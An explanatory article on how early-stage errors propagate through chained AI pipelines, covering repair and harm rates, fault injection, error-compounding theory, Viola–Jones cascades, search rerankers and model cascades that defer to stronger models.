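# How early-stage errors affect the outcome of chained AI pipelines

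## What is a chained AI pipeline, and how is a stage's influence measured?

A chained AI pipeline is a series of AI models, agents or people in which each one works from the output of the one before it. Each member is a *stage*, and a *handoff* is the point at which one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. *Upstream* means earlier in the chain and *downstream* means later. An *agent* here is a language model with instructions, a running record of its work and some way to act, such as searching the web or running code.

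Suppose a research firm wants a one-page report on every company that files annual accounts, and splits the work among three agents. The extractor pulls revenue figures from the filing, the calculator turns them into a growth rate, and the writer puts the growth rate into prose. One filing shows revenue of $480 million this year and $400 million last year, which is growth of 20%. For this year's revenue, the extractor mistakenly picks up $440 million, which is the revenue of the largest division alone. Even if the calculator makes no arithmetic errors, it will get 10%, and the writer may then explain why the company is slowing down, with nothing in the report to show that the mistake came from the extractor.

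Later stages could catch this error if they had more information. If the extractor also passed on the figures for each division, the calculator could add them up and find that $440 million is too low. If the writer had the filing, it could look the number up. The effect of an early error therefore depends a good deal on what later stages do, which raises two questions: how much does an early stage decide the final result, and how can the people who build a pipeline make later stages check what they receive? A *gate* is a check at a handoff that can stop, correct or flag an output. A *verifier* is whatever carries out the check, which can be a program, the same model, another model or a person.

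### Kinds of chain

A cascade classifier sorts items through a series of tests, usually starting with those that need little computation. In face detection, for example, an early stage permanently rejects image patches that clearly contain no face, and only the remaining patches go on to the slower, more thorough stages.

Compound AI systems join several models and tools into one product. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, argued that the best results in AI increasingly come from such systems rather than from single models. A common example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages in a collection of documents and a language model answers from them. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents a compound system as a graph whose arrows carry one module's output to another as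 input. Each arrow is a handoff, and a straight chain is the simplest such graph. According to *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, people in the field often use "compound AI system" interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline".

In an agent pipeline, each stage is an agent with its own role, as in the filing example. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple form called the *strict pipeline*, in which each stage after the first sees only its predecessor's output and never the original task. The stages in the study extract the quantities from a maths problem, set up the calculation, compute it and format the answer. *Re-grounding* means giving a later stage the original task or sources again, along with the upstream output.

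In clinical workflows, a stage can be a person. An AI system may mark a suspicious spot on a scan and a radiologist then reads the marked scan, or the radiologist may read the scan first and the AI system second. The radiologist has an error rate and some tendency to defer to the results of earlier stages.

### Frequency, sensitivity and share of failures

People who ask which stage matters most may mean any of three things. *Frequency* is how often a stage turns a sound input into a faulty output, so passing on an inherited error does not count. *Sensitivity* is how much one error at that stage raises the chance of a wrong final result. A similar measure in reliability engineering is Birnbaum importance, which *Reliability Modeling, Analysis and Prediction of Wireless Mobile Communications* (2018) defines as the chance that a system works when one part is perfect, minus the chance that it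 works when that part has failed. Multiplying frequency by sensitivity gives the number of final failures that the stage accounts for, and dividing that number by the total number of final failures gives the stage's *share of final failures*.

The three measures can rank the same stages quite differently. Here are invented numbers for 1,000 filings. A report counts as wrong if it gives the wrong growth rate, and no run contains more than one error, which keeps the sums simple.

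| Stage | Errors that start there | Chance that one error spoils the report | Wrong reports | Share of wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 60 | 0.6 | 36 | 60% |
| Calculator | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 15% |
| Writer | 150 | 0.1 | 15 | 25% |

The writer makes by far the most errors, but most of them, such as misspelling a subsidiary's name, don't affect the growth rate. The calculator rarely makes errors, but they nearly always make the report wrong because the writer copies the rate it receives. The extractor has neither the most errors nor the highest sensitivity, yet it accounts for most of the wrong reports. Eliminating all of the writer's errors would correct at most 15 reports out of 60, and doing the same for the calculator, which has the highest sensitivity, would correct at most nine.

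Share is the right number for deciding what to fix in a pipeline as it runs today, but sensitivity is more useful when conditions are about to change. Suppose the firm plans to move into a country with unfamiliar filing formats and expects the extractor's errors to triple to 180. If sensitivity stays at 0.6, the firm should expect those errors to cause 108 wrong reports.

When errors interact, the steps' shares of the blame may not add up to 100%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) considers a run that fails only when two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible and the total blame is 200%. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. In this example, each step gets half.

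Some published work confuses these quantities. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, score each stage of a workflow by the expected loss in final accuracy if that stage errs. This score measures sensitivity, so a stage could rank first and almost never make a mistake, but they call the high-scoring stages "error-prone", which describes frequency. They list frequencies only for kinds of fault, such as a misread instruction or lost context, and not for stages. Frequency and share also differ in real systems. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, found that the final stage, which writes the answer, was at fault more often than any other, although 71% of the wrong answers had a fault somewhere before it.

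### Repair, harm and retention

How sensitive the result is to an upstream error depends on what each downstream stage does with it. Two rates describe this. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of wrong upstream outputs that the next stage turns into right ones. The *harm rate*, h, is the share of right upstream outputs that it turns into wrong ones. In the example the calculator receives 60 wrong extractions and 940 right ones. Say it computes the correct growth rate for 15 of the wrong ones anyway, and spoils ten of the right ones:

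r = 15 / 60 = 0.25

h = 10 / 940 ≈ 0.01

The writer catches nine more of the extractor's errors, which leaves the 36 in the table. The two rates have very different denominators, which matters when adding a correcting stage. Right inputs outnumber wrong ones by almost 16 to one here, so a harm rate of 1.6% would introduce as many errors as the calculator repairs. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives the carry-over factor used in theories of error accumulation, which is about 0.74 for this calculator.

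The denominator is also worth checking in published figures. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) reports repair and harm percentages for a chain of planner, executor and critic, but does not say what they are percentages of. On one of the three benchmarks, they are consistent with dividing by all runs, whether or not the input was wrong. With that denominator, the calculator's repair rate would be 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%, and the calculator would look nearly useless.

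*Retention* describes the whole pipeline. It is accuracy with a known error in place, divided by the accuracy of the same pipeline without that error. The filing pipeline normally gets 940 reports in 1,000 right. If somebody overwrites the extractor's revenue figure with a wrong one in every run, and 376 reports still come out right, then

retention = 376 / 940 = 0.40

Bu and colleagues make sure both accuracies come from the same design. When they instead divided the accuracy of a faulted, re-grounded pipeline by that of the plain strict one, the ratio rose above 1 for two of their four models, as if the fault had helped. Accuracy can also be low even when retention is high. One model in their tests kept 96% of its accuracy, which was only 38% to begin with.

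### Why researchers inject faults

We can measure the frequency of errors by counting them, at least when we know the correct output for each stage. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened if a stage's output had been different.

A common approach is to have a person or a language model read the logs of finished runs and label what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, sorted the failures into 14 kinds, and reported the percentage for each. These percentages measure how frequent each kind of failure is, not how much a stage influences the final result. The rate at which the final result is wrong when a given stage is wrong doesn't measure that influence either, because some items are hard and make every stage fail together.

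In a second invented example, the writer ignores the other agents and works directly from the filing, so an extraction error cannot affect the report. Of 1,000 filings, 100 are hard, perhaps because the company restated its accounts or changed currency. The extractor and the writer each fail independently on 60% of the hard filings and 10% of the other 900. The logs will then contain 150 runs with a wrong extraction, of which 45, or 30%, end in a wrong report. Of the 850 runs with a right extraction, 105, or about 12%, end in a wrong report. These rates could easily lead a reader to conclude that an extraction error more than doubles the risk of a wrong report, even though it has no effect.

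Using a different model at each stage may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree on the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that one cannot use a label read off a finished transcript to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. For example, Barrak's rule for assigning blame assigns the failure to the planner whenever planner, executor and critic are all wrong, even on a question that each of them would have failed alone. Naveed and colleagues make a smaller mistake. They write in one place that 71% of wrong answers had a fault before the final stage, and in another that such a fault caused them, but their labels support only the first claim.

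*Fault injection* avoids this problem by introducing the error deliberately. The experimenter runs the pipeline as usual and records the result, then replaces one stage's output with a known wrong one ($440 million instead of $480 million), reruns every later stage, and compares the two results. Because the experimenter decides which runs get the error, the difficulty of the filing no longer affects that choice. In the example where the writer ignores the extractor, 15% of reports would be wrong with or without the injected error, so the measured effect would correctly be zero.

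Hardware engineers have long multiplied the frequency of a fault by the system's sensitivity to it. For example, *Architectural-Space Exploration of Heterogeneous Reliability and Checkpointing Modes for Out-of-Order Superscalar Processors* (2018) multiplies the chance of a stray bit flip in a processor component by the fraction of injected faults that led to an error.

Deliberately changing a system can also separate the effects of failures that occur together in logs. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that each held half of a puzzle. Pairs that failed to combine their information mostly failed to recheck the answer as well, so the transcripts could not show whether rechecking mattered by itself. Changing the prompts settled this for the spatial puzzles. When the prompts told agents to combine their facts without telling them to recheck, nearly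 all of the improvement from prompting disappeared.

Shah points out that rerunning a chain from an early step also regenerates every later step, and because language models are partly random, even an irrelevant early step can seem to have an effect. Ro and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero for this reason. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also recommend a control in which the experimenter restores the saved state, changes nothing and checks that the run comes out as before. In one of their tests, the restored copies all agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 20 of 24 cases.

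More basically, injection measures only the effect of the error the experimenter chose. Bu and colleagues insert a bogus step and a forced wrong answer, and a subtler mistake might be easier or harder for later stages to catch. Injection also can't measure how often a stage errs, because the experimenter sets that rate. Estimating a stage's share of failures therefore requires ordinary runs to measure how often the stage errs, injected runs to measure how an error affects the outcome, and some reason to think the injected errors resemble natural ones.

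## How do errors add up along a chain in theory?

### The product rule

The simplest theory multiplies the accuracies of the stages. If a chain has n stages, each is right with probability p independently of the others, and the final result is right only when every stage is right, then

P(final result right) = pⁿ

If ten stages are each 95% accurate, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% per step, the chance of a run with no errors falls below one half at 69 steps. Multiplying accuracies this way assumes that steps fail independently and that the answer is correct if and only if every step is, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states.

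Multiplying the stage accuracies gives the same result in any order, so this rule gives no reason to worry about early stages in particular. In a chain of ten stages that are each 0.95 accurate, raising any one of them to 0.99 lifts the final accuracy from 0.60 to 0.62. When the accuracies differ, an equal gain helps most at the weakest stage, wherever it sits. For example, a chain with accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 has a final accuracy of 0.68. Raising the weakest stage by 0.05 brings that to 0.73, while raising the strongest by the same amount brings it to 0.72.

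### Repair and harm

The product rule leaves no room for a later stage to fix anything. Adding the repair rate r and the harm rate h changes that. If aₖ is the share of runs that are right after stage k, then

aₖ₊₁ = (1 − h)·aₖ + r·(1 − aₖ) = r + λ·aₖ, where λ = 1 − h − r is the carry-over factor

With r = 0, this is the product rule again, and p = 1 − h.

If r and h are the same at every stage, accuracy stops changing when a = r + λa, which gives a limit of r/(r + h). This limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. If two chains differ only in their first stage, subtracting one equation from the other cancels r and shows that the gap in accuracy between them is multiplied by λ at every handoff. After n stages, λⁿ⁻¹ of the original gap remains.

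For example, let h = 0.05 and r = 0.30, so that λ = 0.65 and the limit is 0.30/0.35 ≈ 0.857.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak first stage | 0.700 | 0.755 | 0.791 | 0.814 |
| Strong first stage | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.869 |
| Gap | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

A 20-point advantage at the start shrinks to about 5.5 points by the end. The later stages also make the strong chain slightly less accurate. Out of 100 runs, stage 2 receives 90 correct outputs and spoils 4.5 of them, but it receives only 10 wrong outputs and corrects 3.

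In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) generalizes this break-even point. To be worth adding, a stage needs a repair rate more than three times its harm rate when 75% of its inputs are right, and more than 19 times when 95% are. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading a worked solution by another model, Mistral. With the solution, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled ten of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Reitich measures these rates against the answer the receiving model gives alone, rather than the answer it receives, so they are not quite r and h, but the same arithmetic applies.

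In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same recursion for a single model that repeatedly revises its own answer, and tested it on eight models. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision, and the formula closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. When they varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy converged to the same value. However, each model receives the question again in every round, so this is evidence about re-grounded chains, not strict pipelines.

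The outcome is much worse without any repair. Anand and Singh (2026) write the recursion in terms of corrupted outputs in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*. If no stage catches inherited errors, any positive rate of new errors eventually corrupts everything in a long enough chain. If every stage catches all of them, the corrupted share settles at a single stage's rate of new errors. Their simulations follow the same rules as the theory, so they check the algebra and not the behaviour of language models.

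When λ is below 1, later errors matter more. Changing one output at stage k from right to wrong lowers the chance of a right final result by λⁿ⁻ᵏ. In the four-stage example, the drop is 0.27 at the first stage, 0.42 at the second, 0.65 at the third and 1 at the last, where no later stage can repair the error.

Under the product rule, λ = p is also below 1, yet a fault injected into every run lowers final accuracy by the same amount at any stage. This is because two effects cancel exactly. An early fault does less harm to a run that was right, because that run might have gone wrong later anyway, but a late fault has no effect on the runs that were already wrong. With repair, the two effects no longer cancel. In the strong chain above, a fault in every run lowers final accuracy by 25 points at stage 1 and by 87 points at stage 4.

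The rate at which early errors fade therefore depends largely on r, which may be small. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) divides repair into noticing a problem and replacing the output with a correct one. Across the pipelines it compares, models revised what they received between 1.3% and 21% of the time, and on nontrivial problems more than half of the revisions were wrong. If those figures hold for wrong inputs, r is at most about 0.10. With r at 0.10 and h still at 0.05, λ is 0.85, and 12 of the 20 points in the example remain at stage 4.

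The repair rate may also fall along the chain, because the errors that remain after each stage tend to be harder to fix. Suppose half of the wrong outputs have a 60% chance of repair and the other half cannot be repaired. The average repair rate is 30% at the first attempt but 17% at the second, because most of the easy errors have already been fixed. Yang and colleagues treated the rates as constant across rounds and found support for this in their data, but each of their chains used one model on one task. There is less reason to expect constant rates in a pipeline where each stage does a different job.

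A chain can also reduce one kind of error while making another worse. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, passed answers through chains of three models. A score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

### What makes early errors matter more

In a single chain whose final result is either right or wrong, λ cannot exceed 1, so an early error can matter no more than a late one. It matters almost as much when later stages cannot repair it, as when a cascade classifier permanently discards an image patch containing a face.

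Losing the evidence has a similar effect, because a false claim is easiest to check while it is next to its source and harder to check once later agents have summarised it and built on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that in a four-agent pipeline, 24.6% of hallucinations escaped detection at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. In the recursion, this means that r shrinks along the chain, and an error that gets past the first two handoffs is nearly permanent.

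An early error matters *more* than a late one only if the chain differs in some other way, such as having many later steps depend on the same early output. Suppose five calculators each use the extractor's revenue figure to work out a different ratio, each with the earlier λ of 0.65. A wrong revenue figure reduces the number of correct ratios by 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 on average, while an error by one calculator reduces it by one. An early error does more damage whenever the number of steps that depend on it, multiplied by λ, is greater than 1. The same applies to a plan that a team of agents follows. If the report needs all five ratios to be right, a wrong revenue figure nearly always makes it fail, because the chance that all five calculators independently repair the error is 0.30⁵, or about 0.2%.

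Early errors also have more time to cause permanent failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models an agent as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. Suppose a contaminated agent has a 5% chance of recovering and a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step. An error one step before the end then causes permanent failure 5% of the time, while an error long before the end does so half the time. Raising the chance of recovery to 45% per step lowers the risk from an early error to 10%. But if finishing contaminated also counts as failure, late errors are worse, because they leave the least time to recover.

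### Costs at every remaining step

Research on imitation learning has analyzed the case where an error keeps doing harm until the end of the task. In this method, a model learns from recorded demonstrations to copy an expert's actions, such as steering a car in a racing game. Suppose the task has T steps, called the horizon, and the model chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encountered. If each mistake affected only one step, the model would get Tε steps wrong on average. But a mistake can take the car off the track, where the expert never drove and the demonstrations don't help, and the model may then get every remaining step wrong.

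Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on this loss that grows with the square of the horizon T. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a learner that never recovers loses all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread. Doubling the horizon to 200 raises the loss to about 18.8, nearly four times as much. In the 100-step task, the loss from a first mistake falls from 100 steps if it comes at step 1 to one step if it comes at step 100.

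The bound describes the worst case, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost does grow quadratically in some problems. They also show when this is avoidable. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε measures mistakes in the situations the learner itself gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. To achieve a low ε in the situations the learner gets into, their method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it should have done at each point, and retrains the learner on all the data so far.

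*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that recorded demonstrations can be enough for linear growth, without the kind of access to the expert that had long seemed necessary. The proof requires three conditions: the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses one set of parameters for every step, and training penalises the learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. An early mistake can still ruin the rest of the run. The improvement comes from analysing the run as a whole, which shows that a mistake anywhere in it is less likely than the step-by-step calculation suggests.

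Errors again grow quadratically in their analysis if each step has separate parameters or, in general, if the expert acts partly at random. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) cites an earlier proof that, in the worst case, errors grow at least quadratically even if the learner can question the expert during training. A pipeline of separately built stages looks more like the case with separate parameters, although these proofs concern a single learner copying an expert, not a series of language models.

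Growth can be faster still when errors vary in size, as they do in robot control. A small deviation in the position of an arm can become larger at the next step, which means λ is above 1. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a learner's error can grow as fast as 2ᵀ even when its training error is low. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), demonstrations that cover enough different situations prevent this. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked small deviations from individual states in trained systems and found that they often grew. States in which they clearly died out were uncommon. The paper recommends explicitly training for recovery instead of expecting it to emerge.

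### From one number to a matrix

A single λ cannot distinguish a stage that copies false facts from one that drifts off topic. REPA, a model that Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, introduced, replaces λ with matrices. Yu and colleagues run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and a language model scores how much the two runs differ at each agent's input and output. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of difference: factual error, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. They then fit two matrices for every agent:

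input difference = A × (planted difference and differences from earlier agents)

output difference = M × input difference

The matrix A describes how errors reach the agent, and M describes what the agent does with them. One entry of M, for instance, gives the amount of hallucination in the output that goes with a factual error in the input. To predict the effect on the final answer of a three-agent chain, REPA multiplies the matrices in order:

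final difference = M₃A₃ × M₂A₂ × M₁A₁ × planted difference

If there were only one kind of error, each pair MA would be a single number with the same role as λ. In a branching workflow, REPA adds up the contributions from every path between the planted error and the final answer, so it can represent an early output that reaches the answer by several routes.

The main test used six workflows, built on three sizes of Qwen model, with questions that require combining several documents. REPA predicted the final difference from the planted difference alone. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.84, where 1 means a perfect match in order. Direct regression, which fits one matrix from the planted difference to the final one, averaged 0.47.

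This is good evidence that measurements of individual agents can be combined to predict which conditions are most vulnerable. REPA predicts the size of the effect much less well. Its average error was about 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, barely better than the 0.25 of direct regression. Some of its lead in ranking may come from better information, because its matrices distinguish an error shown to every agent from an error shown to one, while the direct regression pools the two cases. Across ten further sets of questions, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

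### Correlated errors

The product rule gives the exact chance that every stage is right if each stage's accuracy is measured only on cases where all earlier stages were right. Multiplying accuracies measured for each stage separately can give the wrong answer.

If ten stages are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, all ten are right in about 60% of runs. If they all fail on the same 5% of cases, the figure rises to 95%. If no two ever fail on the same case, it falls to 50%. Correlation between errors can therefore raise the figure by up to about 35 percentage points but lower it by only about 10.

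In a series of checks, only one has to catch an error, so checks that tend to miss the same errors let more through than independent checks would. Multiplying the three escape rates in *The Hallucination Snowball* predicts that 10.6% of hallucinations will get past every check. The measured figure was 16.2%, plausibly because a claim that gets past one check is more likely to get past the next.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) uses the product of the step accuracies as a reference point for a real pipeline. The pipeline decides how value-added tax applies to a sale between companies or consumers in Europe. It has five steps: classify the goods, determine the jurisdiction, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller (a reverse charge). In Santos's chain-error model, the pipeline's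 accuracy is higher than the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when errors are spread over different cases or handoffs cause failures.

The pilot ran 40 invented cases five times each on Claude Haiku 4.5. It kept the five steps, tools and checks the same and changed only how many workers shared the steps. If each step had a fixed accuracy and errors were independent, the score would be the same however the steps were divided. The table shows where the first fault occurred in the failed runs. Classification and the exemption check were never the first to fail. The last column can be calculated from the others if we assume that successful runs had no faulty steps.

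| Workers | Final accuracy | First fault: jurisdiction | First fault: rate | First fault: reverse charge | Reverse-charge accuracy after sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 23 | 0 | 33 | 144/177 = 81% |
| 2 | 83% | 0 | 15 | 19 | 166/185 = 90% |
| 3 | 83% | 7 | 10 | 17 | 166/183 = 91% |
| 5 | 77% | 6 | 1 | 39 | 154/193 = 80% |

With five workers, jurisdiction was right in 97% of runs, but the reverse-charge step failed in a fifth of the runs that reached it without an earlier error, compared with a tenth with two workers. Eight more error-free runs reached that step with five workers, and those may have been hard cases, but they are too few to account for 20 more failures. Santos attributes the extra failures to the handoff, because a worker that decides the reverse charge alone has to reconcile records it did not produce. If that is right, the handoff lowers accuracy below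 what the steps could achieve separately.

The errors also appear to cluster. The single worker got 96% of domestic sales right but only 60% of invoices that mixed goods and services. If several steps are error-prone on the mixed invoices, their errors will overlap and the chain's accuracy will be higher than the product of the steps' accuracies. Santos does not estimate the correlation, so the pilot illustrates both effects but doesn't show which is larger. The pilot is also small, and none of its four main comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

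Santos also accounts for repair through retries. If a step is right with probability p, and validation catches and fixes a share q of its failures, the step's accuracy becomes p + (1 − p)q. Retries can help a lot when the fault is visible. When Santos forced the single worker to time out and start again, its accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, apparently because validation could screen several fresh attempts. These runs used 2.9 times the usual number of tokens.

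To test a fault that passes validation, Santos replaced one step's record with a wrong one in the correct format. The step varied from case to case. Retention was 56% with one worker, 42% with two or three, and 40% with five. The workers replaced the planted record in about 78% of these runs, yet only 31% to 41% of the final answers were right. The new record was sometimes also wrong, and in other runs later workers had used the planted one before it was replaced.

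## What do cascade classifiers show about early mistakes?

In a cascade classifier, any later stage can still remove an item that an early stage wrongly accepted, but none can recover an item that the early stage wrongly rejected. An early stage can therefore have a very large or a very small influence on the outcome, depending on which of these errors it makes.

### The Viola–Jones face detector

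The best-known cascade is the face detector in Viola and Jones's *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), built to run on video at 15 frames per second. It checks small windows of many sizes across the whole picture for faces. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, also by Viola and Jones, puts the number of windows in a typical image at about 50,000, with at most a few dozen faces among them. Nearly all of the detector's work is therefore rejecting windows.

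The first stage computes only two features, which test whether the eye region is darker than the upper cheeks and whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose. Together they take about 60 processor instructions. The detector drops any window that fails this stage and sends the rest to a second stage with ten features. Later stages are larger. A window counts as a face only if it passes all 38 stages. The full detector has more than 6,000 features, but on a large test set it computed an average of only ten per window.

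Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, give two formulas for a cascade with K stages:

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K = ∏ dᵢ

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K = ∏ fᵢ

D is the share of faces that the whole cascade detects, and F is the share of non-faces that it wrongly accepts. For each stage i, dᵢ and fᵢ are the same shares among only the windows that reach that stage, so D is exactly the product of the dᵢ and F is exactly the product of the fᵢ.

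Suppose a cascade has ten stages, and each one passes 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces. The whole cascade then has a detection rate of D = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and a false positive rate of F = 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or about six in a million. At 50,000 windows per image, that is about one false alarm every three or four images. Ten stages that each let through nearly a third of non-faces can therefore be very accurate together, provided that each almost never rejects a face.

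The repair rate is zero for a rejected face, whereas each later stage removes 70% of the false acceptances it receives. If the first stage wrongly rejects a window containing a face, the chance of a correct final result for that window drops from 0.99⁹, or about 91%, to zero. If it wrongly accepts a window without a face, the chance drops by only 0.30⁹, or about two in 100,000.

A first stage that detects 90% of faces therefore caps the whole cascade at 90%, even if the other nine stages are perfect. If they each detect 99%, the cascade detects only 82%. An AI system that clears scans as normal before any radiologist sees them creates a similar cap. Extra false acceptances are much easier to correct. If the first stage passes 60% of non-faces instead of 30%, F doubles to about 12 in a million, and adding an eleventh stage like the others brings it down to 3.5 in a million. The extra stage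 lowers detection by less than one percentage point and adds some computing time.

A stage with a 90% detection rate would cap the whole cascade's detection rate at 90% wherever it sat. The first stage differs from the others because it must classify every window, with the least computation per window. In the ten-stage example, it rejects 35,000 of the 50,000 windows, more than twice as many as all the later stages together.

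### How designers protect the early stages

Each stage computes a score for the window and accepts the window if the score is above a threshold. AdaBoost, the learning method that Viola and Jones used, normally chooses a threshold that keeps the total number of errors low, counting a missed face the same as a false alarm. Viola and Jones lowered the first stage's threshold until it passed every face in a validation set. The stage then also passed 40% of the non-faces, which later stages could reject.

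The rest of the cascade was built in a similar way. The designer sets a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate for each stage. Training adds features until the stage rejects enough non-faces, and lowers the threshold as needed to keep the detection rate above the minimum. The next stage learns from non-faces that all the earlier stages accepted, so its task is harder than theirs.

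Lowering a threshold after training is not ideal, because AdaBoost has already picked the features to reduce total errors rather than missed faces in particular. Viola and Jones therefore changed the training to weight a missed face several times as heavily as a false alarm. When both versions of the full detector were set to find 91% of faces, the new one produced about half as many false alarms.

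With these precautions, a cascade can reject windows permanently with little loss of accuracy. Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten stages, each with 20 features, with a single classifier that applied 200 features to every window. The two were about equally accurate, and the cascade was almost ten times faster.

### Search

Many search systems work in two steps. A fast *retriever* picks perhaps 100 documents from a large collection, and a slower, more accurate *reranker* puts them in order. The reranker never sees a document the retriever left out, which *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (2025) calls the "bounded recall problem". *LUCid* (2026), which deals with retrieving a user's past conversations, proves that the reranker's selection can't contain more of the relevant items than the retriever's, because it is a subset of the retriever's selection.

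The cap can be low. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) reports how many of the relevant documents its retriever placed in the top 100 and the top 1,000 on four tasks:

| Task | In the top 100 | In the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 41% | 87% |
| Writing | 44% | 75% |
| Twitter | 34% | 63% |
| Congress | 31% | 51% |

On the math task, a perfect reranker given 100 documents would still miss 59% of the relevant ones. Giving it 1,000 would reduce that to 13%, but it would have to process ten times as many documents. Passing more documents to the reranker is the search equivalent of lowering the first stage's threshold in a cascade classifier.

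A higher cap helps only if the reranker ranks the documents it receives well. In the same experiments, one reranking method raised a score for the quality of the top ten results from 0.187 to 0.281 on the Congress task but lowered it from 0.211 to 0.080 on the Writing task, even though the relevant documents were available in both cases.

The cap also changes with the queries. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) covers searches in which people describe something whose name they have forgotten. On development data, the retriever's first 1,000 results often included the right item for more than 80% of queries. On the test queries the figure was 63%, so the later stages could not find the right item for the other 37%.

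Some systems let a later stage look beyond the documents that an earlier stage retrieved. *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) studies a method that links each document in the collection to its nearest neighbours beforehand. As the reranker works through the retriever's list, the system also gives it the neighbours of documents it has already ranked. The reranker can therefore find a document that the retriever missed, as long as that document resembles one that the retriever found.

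### Cheap models that defer to stronger ones

In a language-model cascade, a cheap model answers first. The system keeps the answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise *defers* the question to a stronger, more expensive model. The irreversible mistake here is accepting a wrong answer, because the question then never reaches the stronger model.

Let c be the share of questions that the system keeps, a the cheap model's accuracy on those, and b the strong model's accuracy on the deferred ones. The accuracy of the cascade is then

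A = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, provide real numbers. JEV is a commercial model that returns a decision and its probability, without any written reasoning. On 4,850 items it judged which of two responses was better, or whether an answer agreed with the evidence. Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgment, and considered a confidence threshold of 0.9:

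| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher (keep) | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 (defer) | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

The share kept is 3,744 / 4,850 = 0.772, so

A = 0.772 × 94.7% + 0.228 × 75.0% ≈ 90.2%

GPT-6 alone would get 90.0%, so the cascade is as accurate while sending fewer than a quarter of the items to GPT-6.

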